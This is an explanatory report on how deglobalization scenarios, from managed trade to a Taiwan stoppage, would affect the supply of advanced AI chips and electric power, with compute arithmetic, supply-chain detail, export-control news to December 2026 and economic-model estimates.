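# How Deglobalization Would Affect the Supply of Advanced Chips and Electric Power for AI

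## What an AI training run needs from world trade

Deglobalization is a sustained fall in cross-border trade, investment and technology transfer, either across the whole economy or only in strategic goods. It can be as mild as tariffs that move a factory while most goods keep crossing borders, or as severe as a war that closes Taiwan's ports. Decoupling is narrower and means that two countries or blocs deliberately remove the trade links between them, in all goods or in chosen sectors. Deglobalization can happen without decoupling, as when a blockade ends trade that neither buyer nor seller wanted to give up. Two countries can also decouple without reducing world trade as a whole if each finds other partners.

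Artificial intelligence depends on trade because its largest projects use hardware on an industrial scale, and no country makes all of that hardware alone. The United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing, buys much of its equipment abroad. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts US spending on data centers, and on the computers and communications equipment that fill them, at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman estimates, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Imports account for almost all of the difference, at about one percentage point of the 1.3.

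That import figure is partly an assumption. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went to imports: close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only about 10% for construction. He adds that the trade data suggest the true share could be higher. It is hardly disputed that the share is large, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) likewise describes a boom that relies on chips, servers and networking gear the country does not make. But the import share of spending is only a rough measure of dependence, because lacking a part that costs very little can still halt an assembly line. It therefore helps to know what a training run physically consumes.

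### Measuring a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips pass text and other data through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, shift the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

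As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the model and about four more on the backward pass, when the chips work out the corrections. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed count.

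The same study explains why regulators and researchers settled on this unit. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, in a fairly regular way; a developer can estimate the total before training starts; and the total tracks the cost. Erben and colleagues also warn that the link to capability has weakened. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, and newer models gain some of their ability from extra computation at the moment of answering. FLOP is still the right unit for a question about trade, because it converts directly into hardware:

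run size = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

The H100, a chip the American company Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, estimated in its 2024 paper *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

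The formula is also a check on the rule of thumb. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a normal length for such a run.

Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. An H100 is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the 100,000-chip run above would come to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic on the same hardware. Two estimates of the largest possible run can differ by a factor of two solely because they assume different number formats.

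Trade affects the number of chips and their speed. Developers have limited control over the other two terms, which are the share of peak speed the chips achieve and the length of the run. Erben and colleagues put that share between 20% and 60% for language models, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. Chips spend the rest of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Leading runs last two to four months, and researchers doubt that any will exceed a year. A laboratory that lost three quarters of its chips could in principle do the same total computation by stretching a three-month run to twelve months. But that would occupy its remaining chips for the whole year, and it could not offset a further loss of chips the same way.

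*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an analysis in which larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of past growth in training computation, better chips for about 27% and longer runs for about 33%. So roughly two thirds of the growth depended on manufacturing chips and, usually, shipping them across a border.

### One chip, from drawing to data center

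An Nvidia chip begins in California as a design, which engineers spend a year or more refining and fitting to one manufacturing process. Nvidia owns no factory that could make the chip, so it sends the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. "Leading-edge" means the densest processes in volume production, about 5 nanometers and below. The number is now just the name of a generation and doesn't correspond to any length on the chip.

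At TSMC's plant, the chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across that may well come from Japan. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a mask that carries the pattern. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and an etching machine cuts through them into the material below. The cycle then repeats for the next layer, and the full process takes hundreds of steps.

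The exposure step is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older and more common type, can print very small features only by exposing the same layer several times, which adds steps and chances for error. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns in fewer steps. A modern chip needs EUV for its finest layers and DUV for many of the rest. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines.

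The finished processor is useless for AI without fast memory beside it. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

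The memory goes to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to the processor. This stage, called advanced packaging, places several chips on a common base so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets an H100's processor among six stacks of HBM. Packaging used to mean putting a protective case around a chip, but it has become a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists CoWoS, HBM and advanced wafers as the main limits on how many AI chips the world can make.

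From there the chip goes to an assembler, often in Taiwan or Mexico, which mounts it in a server with networking parts, power supplies and cooling. The server then goes to a data center in the United States, in Texas for example. By then the chip has depended on firms in at least six countries, not counting the suppliers of chemicals and gases or the companies that make parts for the chipmaking machines.

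### One megawatt

An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a countertop microwave. The rest of the server and the building around it use about as much again. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's own H100 server, which holds eight chips rated at 700 watts each, draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.82 times the chips' combined rating. Cooling and other losses add about 8% in an efficient data center. One megawatt supports about 500 of the newer 1,000-watt chips or about 730 H100s. At the H100 rate, the 100,000-chip cluster in the example above would need close to 140 megawatts.

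Electricity seldom travels far across borders, but much of the equipment and fuel used to produce and deliver it does. A new gas-fired plant in Texas would burn American gas, probably in a turbine from a manufacturer based in the United States, Germany or Japan. The large transformers that raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the data center often come from South Korea or Mexico, and the batteries that smooth the supply are likely to contain Chinese cells. A plant in Taiwan or Japan would also depend on gas delivered by tanker, and it would need the next cargo within weeks, whereas a turbine runs for decades after delivery.

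### What exists and what arrives each year

A trade cut-off stops new AI chips from arriving, as it does new turbines, but does not switch off those already in place. Most forms of deglobalization affect the flow of chips that factories make each year rather than the installed base, which is the stock of chips already in data centers.

Analysts add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on chips' specifications, which their real performance does not always match, and most of the estimates have uncertainty ranges that span a factor of about two.

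In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total of AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That is somewhat more than the number in use, because it includes chips not yet installed and does not subtract retired ones. New shipments have since become very large relative to that total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

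The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that pace had held for many years and no chip had ever been retired, the total stock of computing power would also grow 2.5-fold a year, and 60% of it would be less than a year old. If all chip production then stopped, existing data centers would keep running, and a laboratory could still train a model as large as its last. But after one year the world would have only 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%.

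A country's position after a cut-off also depends on how many chips it already has. Since 2022, by Epoch AI's count from customs records, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A single training run uses only a small part of a large national stock. The record for one data center, which Epoch AI tracks separately, rose from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. A country with millions of H100e could therefore train larger models without new chips, if it can connect enough of them and is willing to take them away from customers. The stock becomes less useful as it ages. The median gap between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it has been 3.9 years.

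### Dearer or unavailable

A tariff raises the price of a chip, while a blockade, or the loss of a machine that has no substitute, makes the chip impossible to buy. These have quite different effects on a training run, though news coverage tends to call both supply shocks.

If a tariff raises hardware prices by 25%, a laboratory with a fixed hardware budget can buy 20% fewer chips, so its largest training run must be 20% smaller or take 25% longer. Because the computing capacity of the largest single data center doubles every seven months, this loss amounts to a delay of a little over two months. If shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stop, no budget would be large enough, because a processor cannot train a model without memory.

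The cost of the parts also suggests that the industry could bear steep price rises. Epoch AI estimates that the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took roughly $53 billion of components in 2025, counting processors, packaging, memory and boards. Even if the price of every one of those parts doubled, the extra bill would be small beside the $840 billion a year that now goes into American data centers. (The figures cover different years and territories, so this is only a rough comparison.)

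Buyers have recently kept building data centers despite higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that prices had climbed for direct inputs to data centers, including memory chips, while investment in data centers rose sharply. Tariffs have not yet seriously tested buyers' willingness to pay more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in April 2026 that AI-related goods were entering the United States almost free of tariffs, largely because President Trump had exempted them in mid-2025.

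Price and quantity are harder to separate when factories are already full. A higher price then adds no chips for a year or more and mainly determines who gets the existing ones, so a rich laboratory can pay more while a poorer buyer can't get enough. In 2025, AI companies outbid others for memory, which raised prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles.

A legal export ban does not always keep goods out. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. For buyers of smuggled chips, the ban raised the price but did not cut off supply. A ban on exporting EUV lithography machines comes much closer to stopping supply,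 because each machine weighs about 165 tons and needs regular service from its maker.

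## Five ways trade could shrink

The harm a trade barrier does depends on which goods it covers and how many makers of those goods take part in it. The five scenarios range from today's tariffs to a world in which each large economy has to make its own chips. They can overlap, and one can lead to another.

| Scenario | What stops crossing borders | What still crosses | Onset | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
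| Managed trade | Little, apart from goods refused a licence | Most chips, tools, materials and fuel, often at a higher price | Months to years | Open-ended |
| Input cut-off | One input, such as a tool, a mineral or a fuel | Everything else | Days to weeks | Weeks to several years |
| Two-bloc split | Strategic technology between a US-aligned and a China-aligned group | Technology within each bloc, ordinary goods between them | Months to years | Decades |
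| Taiwan stoppage | Taiwan's chip exports | Other countries' chips, unless the war spreads | Days | Months to years |
| National self-sufficiency | Chips and power equipment between all large economies | Some raw materials and ordinary goods | Years | Decades |

The last two columns are rough judgments. They rest on how quickly past controls took effect and how long chip plants take to build.

### Managed trade and the single-input cut-off

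In managed trade, governments use tariffs, subsidies and licences to move production, but most goods still cross borders. A government may start managing trade without a crisis, simply because it wants factories at home or worries about depending on another country's. *AI Ascendancy* (Schaub, Sreedharan and Zhang, 2024) lists support for domestic chipmaking of $52.7 billion in the United States under a 2022 law, $43 billion in the European Union and $10 billion in India.

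The January 2026 agreement between the United States and Taiwan is an example. Washington lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwan promised $250 billion of investment by its companies, including TSMC, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees. Under separate terms for chips, a Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States may import two and a half times the plant's planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and one and a half times after the plant opens. A company building a plant designed to process 100,000 wafers a year could therefore import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. The tariff gives companies a reason to build in America without keeping Taiwan's chips out in the meantime.

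Managed trade also leaves governments with product lists, licensing offices and ownership checks. A government that already decides who gets licences can stop granting them, which creates an input cut-off. In an input cut-off, a state withholds one input, or a war interrupts its supply, while other trade continues.

A cut-off can arise from a dispute unrelated to chips, even between friendly countries. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened its controls on chemicals that chipmakers in South Korea, a fellow American ally, needed. South Korean plants kept running, partly because Japan continued to approve many shipments, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. By contrast, China still cannot buy EUV machines, which only ASML makes. The Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019, and the cut-off shows no sign of ending. Larger disruptions followed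 in 2025 and 2026, with China's mineral controls and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

A cut-off begins when officials stop issuing licences or ships stop sailing, but factories keep working until their stocks run out. That delay gives the two sides time to strike a bargain and return to managed trade. If the side that was cut off instead withholds an input of its own, and neither backs down, the two sides ban more and more goods until the result begins to look like a split between blocs.

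### A split between blocs

In a two-bloc split, countries aligned with the US and countries aligned with China would stop trading strategic technology with each other, including AI chips, the machines that make them and the software used to design them. The two blocs could still trade ordinary goods such as soybeans and furniture.

A split could start with retaliation, a war, or a law that obliges allies to choose sides. It would take at least months, because allies have to agree on what to forbid and some of them could lose a lot of sales. It would probably also be hard to reverse. Once a Chinese company has paid to develop its own etching machine, it has less reason to return to its American supplier, and the supplier may have cut its capacity after losing the customer.

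Countries that trade with both groups, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, are the difficult cases. If they remain open to both, restricted chips can pass through them, as the hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100-equivalents in China suggest. The United States then has to police its partners' customers as well as its own exports, and countries that never wanted to join a bloc end up applying its rules.

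### A stoppage in Taiwan

A blockade or a war could end Taiwan's chip exports within days. The world would lose most of its new leading-edge AI chips, and memory makers in South Korea would lose access to the plants that join HBM to processors. Chips from factories elsewhere would still arrive. Taiwan's output could stop even if its factories were undamaged, because the island depends on regular gas deliveries for its electricity.

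How long the stoppage lasts depends largely on whether those factories survive. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, cites two very different estimates. According to one report, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. According to a more pessimistic discussion, world microprocessor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Past wars can't settle which estimate is closer, because none has destroyed a leading-edge chip industry.

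The post also describes what could come next, though its author claims no expertise on China and calls most of this speculation. The United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, which would produce a two-bloc split. Or China might blockade Taiwan or seize some of its outlying islands, and then bargain. A settlement could loosen American export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. Trade would then resume on better terms for China than before. In the worst scenario, each side disables the other's chip plants and hardly anyone can still make advanced chips.

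A split into two trade blocs could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. China relies on Taiwan for much of its computing hardware, so it would lose chips in a war. If the split had already ended those purchases, China would no longer have that supply to lose. Analysts disagree on how much weight Beijing gives to chips in its thinking about Taiwan, so this is a reason for concern more than a prediction.

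### Every large economy for itself

National self-sufficiency means that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and other large economies must each make their own chips and power equipment. It would be the slowest of the five to arrive, since no government could impose it on itself immediately and still have an AI industry. It could follow a long Taiwan stoppage in which each country kept its scarce chips at home. It could also develop if the American bloc broke up because the United States taxed its allies' chips and they withheld machines in return. No country is close to self-sufficiency, and none has announced it as a goal for every part of the supply chain. The scenario is useful mainly as a limiting case, because it shows what each country could do with only its own factories.

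Earlier scenario exercises have divided the future differently. *AI Ascendancy*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, presents four scenarios for the AI chip supply chain in 2040. To develop them, Schaub and colleagues interviewed 17 people, consulted 78 other sources and identified 45 long-running trends, 40 weak signals and 15 possible shocks. They combined these 100 factors in three ways: by having ChatGPT select them at random, by how often the interviewees had mentioned each, and by fitting them to four standard futures that the futurist Jim Dator proposed.

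The "growth" scenario continues the conditions of 2024, with contained conflicts and steadily improving chips, so it resembles managed trade. In "instability", a global conflict breaks the supply chain, stops technical progress and causes a depression. In "transformation", new technology brings in new producers, while "discipline" combines stagnating technology with rivalry and a depression. Each of the four scenarios combines a political outcome with a technical one, which gives a fuller picture of 2040 but makes it hard to tell how much of a shortage comes from trade restrictions and how much from slower technical progress. This report's five trade scenarios hold technology constant so that the effect of trade restrictions can be calculated separately.

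### Where things stood in December 2026

World trade in December 2026 was managed trade. Several input cut-offs were under way, and much of the law needed for a two-bloc split was in force or before Congress.

The truce between the United States and China is the clearest sign that managed trade still held. It dates from the meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and would have expired on November 10, 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported in September that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced a two-month extension. China put its side into effect on November 9. According to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), it will continue until January 10, 2027:

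- to suspend a 24% additional tariff on American goods, while still charging 10%;
- to waive export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies;
- to suspend its measures against 11 US firms on its "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export control list;
- to suspend special port fees on ships with American links.

The United States extended its pause on applying export controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The pause lets many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms keep buying American technology.

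A lapse on January 10 would therefore raise tariffs and also let China withhold minerals and the United States withhold technology from thousands of additional buyers, and both could begin at once. The two governments have not agreed on a longer arrangement. They proposed a $60 billion package of mutual tariff cuts after Xi's visit to Washington in September, but Reuters reported in November that they had yet to finalize it. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they spoke warmly of each other but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The wider summit ended with no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

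The legal basis for American tariffs is uncertain. American courts have struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and his administration has repeatedly said it will replace them with tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Chip tariffs are imposed under a different law, Section 232, which concerns national security. On January 14, 2026, Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, but exempted chips for American data centers.

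The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls on chips, and China may block sales that the United States permits. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times. Then in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% share going to the US government. China has discouraged such purchases to secure customers for its own chipmakers. In the autumn of 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and press reports in November described official guidance that new data centers with state funding use only Chinese AI chips.

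A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent time on one abroad, for example in Malaysia. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to limit this kind of access. The new rule restricts sales to overseas data centers in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It aims to keep companies headquartered in those countries from training advanced models on American chips, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences because the commerce secretary considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get them.

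Johnson adds that Commerce issued the 132-page rule as "interim final," which let it skip the usual advance notice and public comment. A full split into two blocs may take years, but rules like this one can bring about parts of it suddenly.

The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools, could matter more. It would give American allies with large chip industries, including the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to match Washington's controls on China. If they did not, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself. In late November, Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that Congress was negotiating to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. On December 8 the House version included it, along with two bills on chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch,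 Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, said that Congress was on track to pass all three within days with bipartisan support. If the 150 days began at the end of December, the deadline would be the end of May 2027.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said. But this resistance may not last. Stan points out that the Netherlands also criticized American restrictions in 2023, then introduced its own controls on ASML's advanced machines the same year and has tightened them several times since.

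Washington has used invitations as well as threats. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, which Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign. By August 2026, *Tech blocs of the new Cold War* (Yu, 2026) described the United States as pushing allies to pick a side, and the rivalry as moving from export controls toward competing international AI systems. The Dutch objections show that the bloc is still far from complete. Its members agree that China should not have the best machines, but they disagree about who decides which machines those are and who bears the lost sales.

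### Is trade actually falling?

In December 2022, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said at a ceremony for the company's new plant in Arizona that globalization and free trade were "almost dead". People in the industry took the remark seriously because TSMC owed its growth to such trade.

Figures for total trade do not support his claim. The World Trade Organization found that the volume of world goods trade was 4.9% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year before, despite the new American tariffs. AI-related goods, including chips, servers and networking equipment, accounted for nearly half of the growth in value. The trend had not reversed in the United States by the autumn of 2026. According to Furman's estimates, the AI boom was still adding to imports in the third quarter, and gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that container imports reached their high for the year in September.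 The DHL Global Connectedness Index, which also counts flows of money, information and people, was close to its record in 2024, at about 25% on a scale from 0% (nothing crosses a border) to 100% (borders and distance no longer matter).

Trade now follows different routes. According to Chinese customs figures published in January 2026, exports to the United States fell by about 20% in 2025, but total Chinese exports rose by about 5% because sales to Southeast Asia grew by about 13% and those to Africa by about a quarter. Some of the goods that went to Southeast Asia were parts for products that factories there then sold to Americans. The United States then buys less from China directly but still depends on Chinese parts. This rerouting works well enough to get around a tariff, but it would help much less if China stopped exporting the parts.

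Chang and the trade statistics can both be right, because trade can be large without being free. A chip that crosses the Pacific under a quota and a security review counts in the statistics the same as one that crossed freely in 2015. Total trade can also grow while particular strategic goods stop moving between particular countries. EUV machines, for example, never reached China. On the evidence to late 2026, the world economy as a whole is not deglobalizing, but trade in the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, which AI depends on, is becoming more restricted.

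### The odds of a conflict over Taiwan

People put a probability on the Taiwan stoppage more often than on the other four scenarios. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. Its prices implied about a 22% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027, and about a 37% chance before 2030. The post gives Xi's age as 72, so it dates from between June 2025 and June 2026. Its author thought 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet accordingly.

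Together, the two prices imply that if there were no invasion by the end of 2027, the chance of one in the following two years would be (37 − 22) / (100 − 22), or about 19%. That is roughly 10% a year, similar to or slightly below the rate that the 22% implies for the period before 2028, so the bettors did not regard 2027 as a year of special risk.

The Chinese army's centenary is in 2027, and some analysts think the army hopes to be ready for a war over Taiwan by then. China has been building barges that could serve as floating harbors and practising landings with civilian ferries. Being ready would not mean that China had decided to attack, however. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, October 1, 2026) reports that US officials now think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. They point to delays in China's military preparations,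 which anti-corruption campaigns have made worse, and to Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. If the Democratic Progressive Party wins again, and especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected, China may consider force. On this view, the risk is low for about a year and could then rise, whereas the Manifold prices spread it fairly evenly over time.

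In the Fortune commentary *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) goes further, arguing that many observers overstate the likelihood of war and that the "2027" story causes needless panic. The American assessment supports part of this, at least for 2027. It is less reassuring about 2028 and 2029, when a chip plant begun today might just be starting production.

All these estimates concern an invasion, and none is the probability that Taiwan's chip exports stop. According to the forum post, the Manifold questions seem not to count blockades or other actions short of a full invasion. Leaving these out makes the questions easier to settle, because bettors have to agree on whether the event happened. Troops landing on Taiwan's main island would be hard to dispute, but China could call a blockade a customs inspection, run it with coast guard ships, let some cargoes through and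 suspend it after a week.

A blockade without an invasion would also make it hard for tankers and cargo planes to get through, so the invasion figure leaves out some of the cases that matter most to chip buyers. It may also include a few that matter less, if a question counts the capture of a small outlying island while TSMC's plants keep shipping, but the omission is probably the larger error. According to the same post, other betting markets gave higher odds to a more limited conflict than to an invasion, and China's increasingly frequent exercises around Taiwan could let it move quickly to a full blockade.

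## What economic models say a trade split would cost

Economists usually estimate the cost of a trade split with a model of the world economy that combines data on what countries and industries buy from each other with equations for how firms and households respond to prices. They raise the cost of trade between some of the countries, solve the equations again and compare incomes with and without the change. Published estimates of the losses range from 0.2% of world output to 12% of income in the worst-hit regions. Much of that range comes from how many goods stop crossing borders in each model. The estimates also depend on assumptions about substitution, which fit AI chips badly.

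### How a barrier becomes a loss of income

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2023) models the world economy as ten regions and six sectors, including electronic equipment. The model uses trade and production data for 2014 and runs to 2040.

A company that buys electronics gets each item from whichever supplier can deliver it most cheaply, counting production costs, tariffs and the cost of crossing the border. When a barrier raises foreign prices, the company switches some items to suppliers that used to be slightly more expensive. It loses the difference between the old lowest price and the new one on each of those items.

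The size of those gaps depends on the trade elasticity, which measures how sharply buyers move away from a country's goods when their price rises. A high value means that suppliers in different countries have similar costs, so switching is cheap. Góes and Bekkers use 7.8 for electronics and 2.8 for business services. If a country loses all its foreign suppliers and costs at home stay the same, their equations imply that the average price of the good rises by this factor:

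(1 ÷ home share)^(1 ÷ trade elasticity)

The home share is the part of spending that already went to domestic producers.

| Home share before the cut-off | Price rise for electronics (elasticity 7.8) | Price rise for business services (elasticity 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 128% |
| 1% | 80% | 418% |

By this formula, a country that made only 1% of its own electronics would pay 80% more after losing every foreign supplier. This mild result assumes that the few domestic producers could expand dozens of times over without their unit costs rising. The price becomes infinite only when the home share is exactly zero. Most countries have a home share of zero for EUV machines, but the model averages these machines in with televisions and telephones instead of treating them as a separate market.

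More expensive electronics then raise costs in every industry that uses them. If electronics make up 5% of a carmaker's costs, a 9% rise in their price raises its total costs by 0.45%. Góes and Bekkers assume that producers can't substitute inputs from one sector for those from another, so the carmaker can't use more steel to make up for fewer chips. It passes the increase on to its customers, some of whom are also producers, and household incomes end up buying less.

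Standard trade models stop at this point. Góes and Bekkers add the spread of ideas, on the theory that managers learn from the inputs they buy. In their model a sector's productivity grows faster when its suppliers are more productive. The growth depends on a sum over all supplying countries, weighted by how much each input matters to the sector's costs:

(share of purchases)^(1 − β) × (supplier's productivity)^β

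The parameter β sets how much new ideas depend on borrowed ones. Góes and Bekkers chose 0.44 because it best reproduced actual economic growth from 2004 to 2019. At that value, a supplier ten times as productive as another contributes about 2.8 times as much learning for the same share of purchases. A poor country that loses its rich suppliers therefore pays more at first and grows more slowly for years.

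This is the most debatable step. Countries that caught up in those years also improved their schools and institutions, but the model includes only growth in labor, capital and traded ideas. If some of the catching up had other causes, β and the estimated long-run losses are too high. However, Góes and Bekkers build on an earlier single-sector model by Buera and Oberfield that used a higher β of 0.6.

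### Everything, or only electronics

Góes and Bekkers assigned every region to either a Western or an Eastern bloc, based on how similarly it votes to the United States and China in the UN General Assembly. The Western bloc includes the United States, the EU, Japan, other rich countries and Latin America. The Eastern bloc consists of China, Russia, India and much of Africa and Southeast Asia. UN votes are an imperfect guide to who would sell chips to whom, and the results depend a good deal on which bloc India is in.

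The full decoupling scenario raised the cost of trade between the blocs by about 160 percentage points, enough to cut that trade by 98%. Losses came to 1–8% of real income in the Western bloc and 8–12% in the Eastern one. These percentages compare total income over the years to 2040 with what it would have been without a split, so a 10% loss does not mean the economy shrinks by 10% in one year.

Most of the damage in poorer regions comes from ideas spreading less. India loses only 1–2% when the model leaves out this effect, because a large country buys mostly from itself, but it loses a further 7–10% by learning less from Western suppliers. Russia loses about the same with or without the effect. When Góes and Bekkers moved Latin America into the Eastern bloc, its losses grew by 100–150%, almost entirely because it no longer learned from the West. A government deciding which bloc to join would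 care more about this lost learning than about tariffs.

Blocking trade only in electronic equipment reduced the losses to 0.4–1.9%. This scenario is closer to the two-bloc split, although it also stops trade in consumer electronics, which that split might allow. China's productivity in electronics falls about as much as under full decoupling, but its other sectors are hardly affected. Góes and Bekkers conclude that the losses from an electronics-only split might be small enough for governments to carry it out.

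However, a small loss of income can accompany a very large loss of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the main AI chips cost $53 billion in 2025, about 0.05% of world output. As a first approximation, the share of income lost when an input becomes scarcer is the input's share of the economy times the percentage fall in its supply. Halving the supply of those components would therefore cost the world less than 0.03% of its income, even though it would halve the number of new chips available for training.

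### Barriers to investment

Chip plants and data centers also depend on money from abroad. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial*, modeled how political distance between countries makes it more expensive to hold assets across borders. Firms in the model produce with labor, ordinary capital and a separate kind of capital for AI, such as processors and data centers. When political tension rises in the model, investors bring money home, imported AI capital becomes more expensive, and firms cut investment and jobs if they are already borrowing as much as lenders allow.

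The estimated loss is the share of lifetime consumption that a household would give up to avoid fragmentation. Under moderate fragmentation, roughly the level since 2022, it is 0.42–1.02%. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, that equals losing $210–510 every year. The low figure applies if AI mostly complements workers, and the high one if it mostly replaces them. About 38% of the loss comes from AI capital.

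The effects vary widely between countries. Moderate fragmentation costs the country that leads in AI 0.21% and the one that lags 1.35% if AI replaces workers, but the leader gains slightly if AI complements them. A "connector" country such as Mexico, on decent terms with both sides, gains 0.51% by passing investment between them. Its gain peaks at an intermediate level of tension and nearly disappears when the blocs separate almost completely.

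Under extreme fragmentation, overall losses reach 2.03–5.20%. Losses grow about fivefold as the index of political distance triples from 0.3 to 0.9. Toledo and Montes-Rojas attribute this disproportionate increase to credit limits, which bind in about 8% of quarters under moderate fragmentation and about half under extreme fragmentation.

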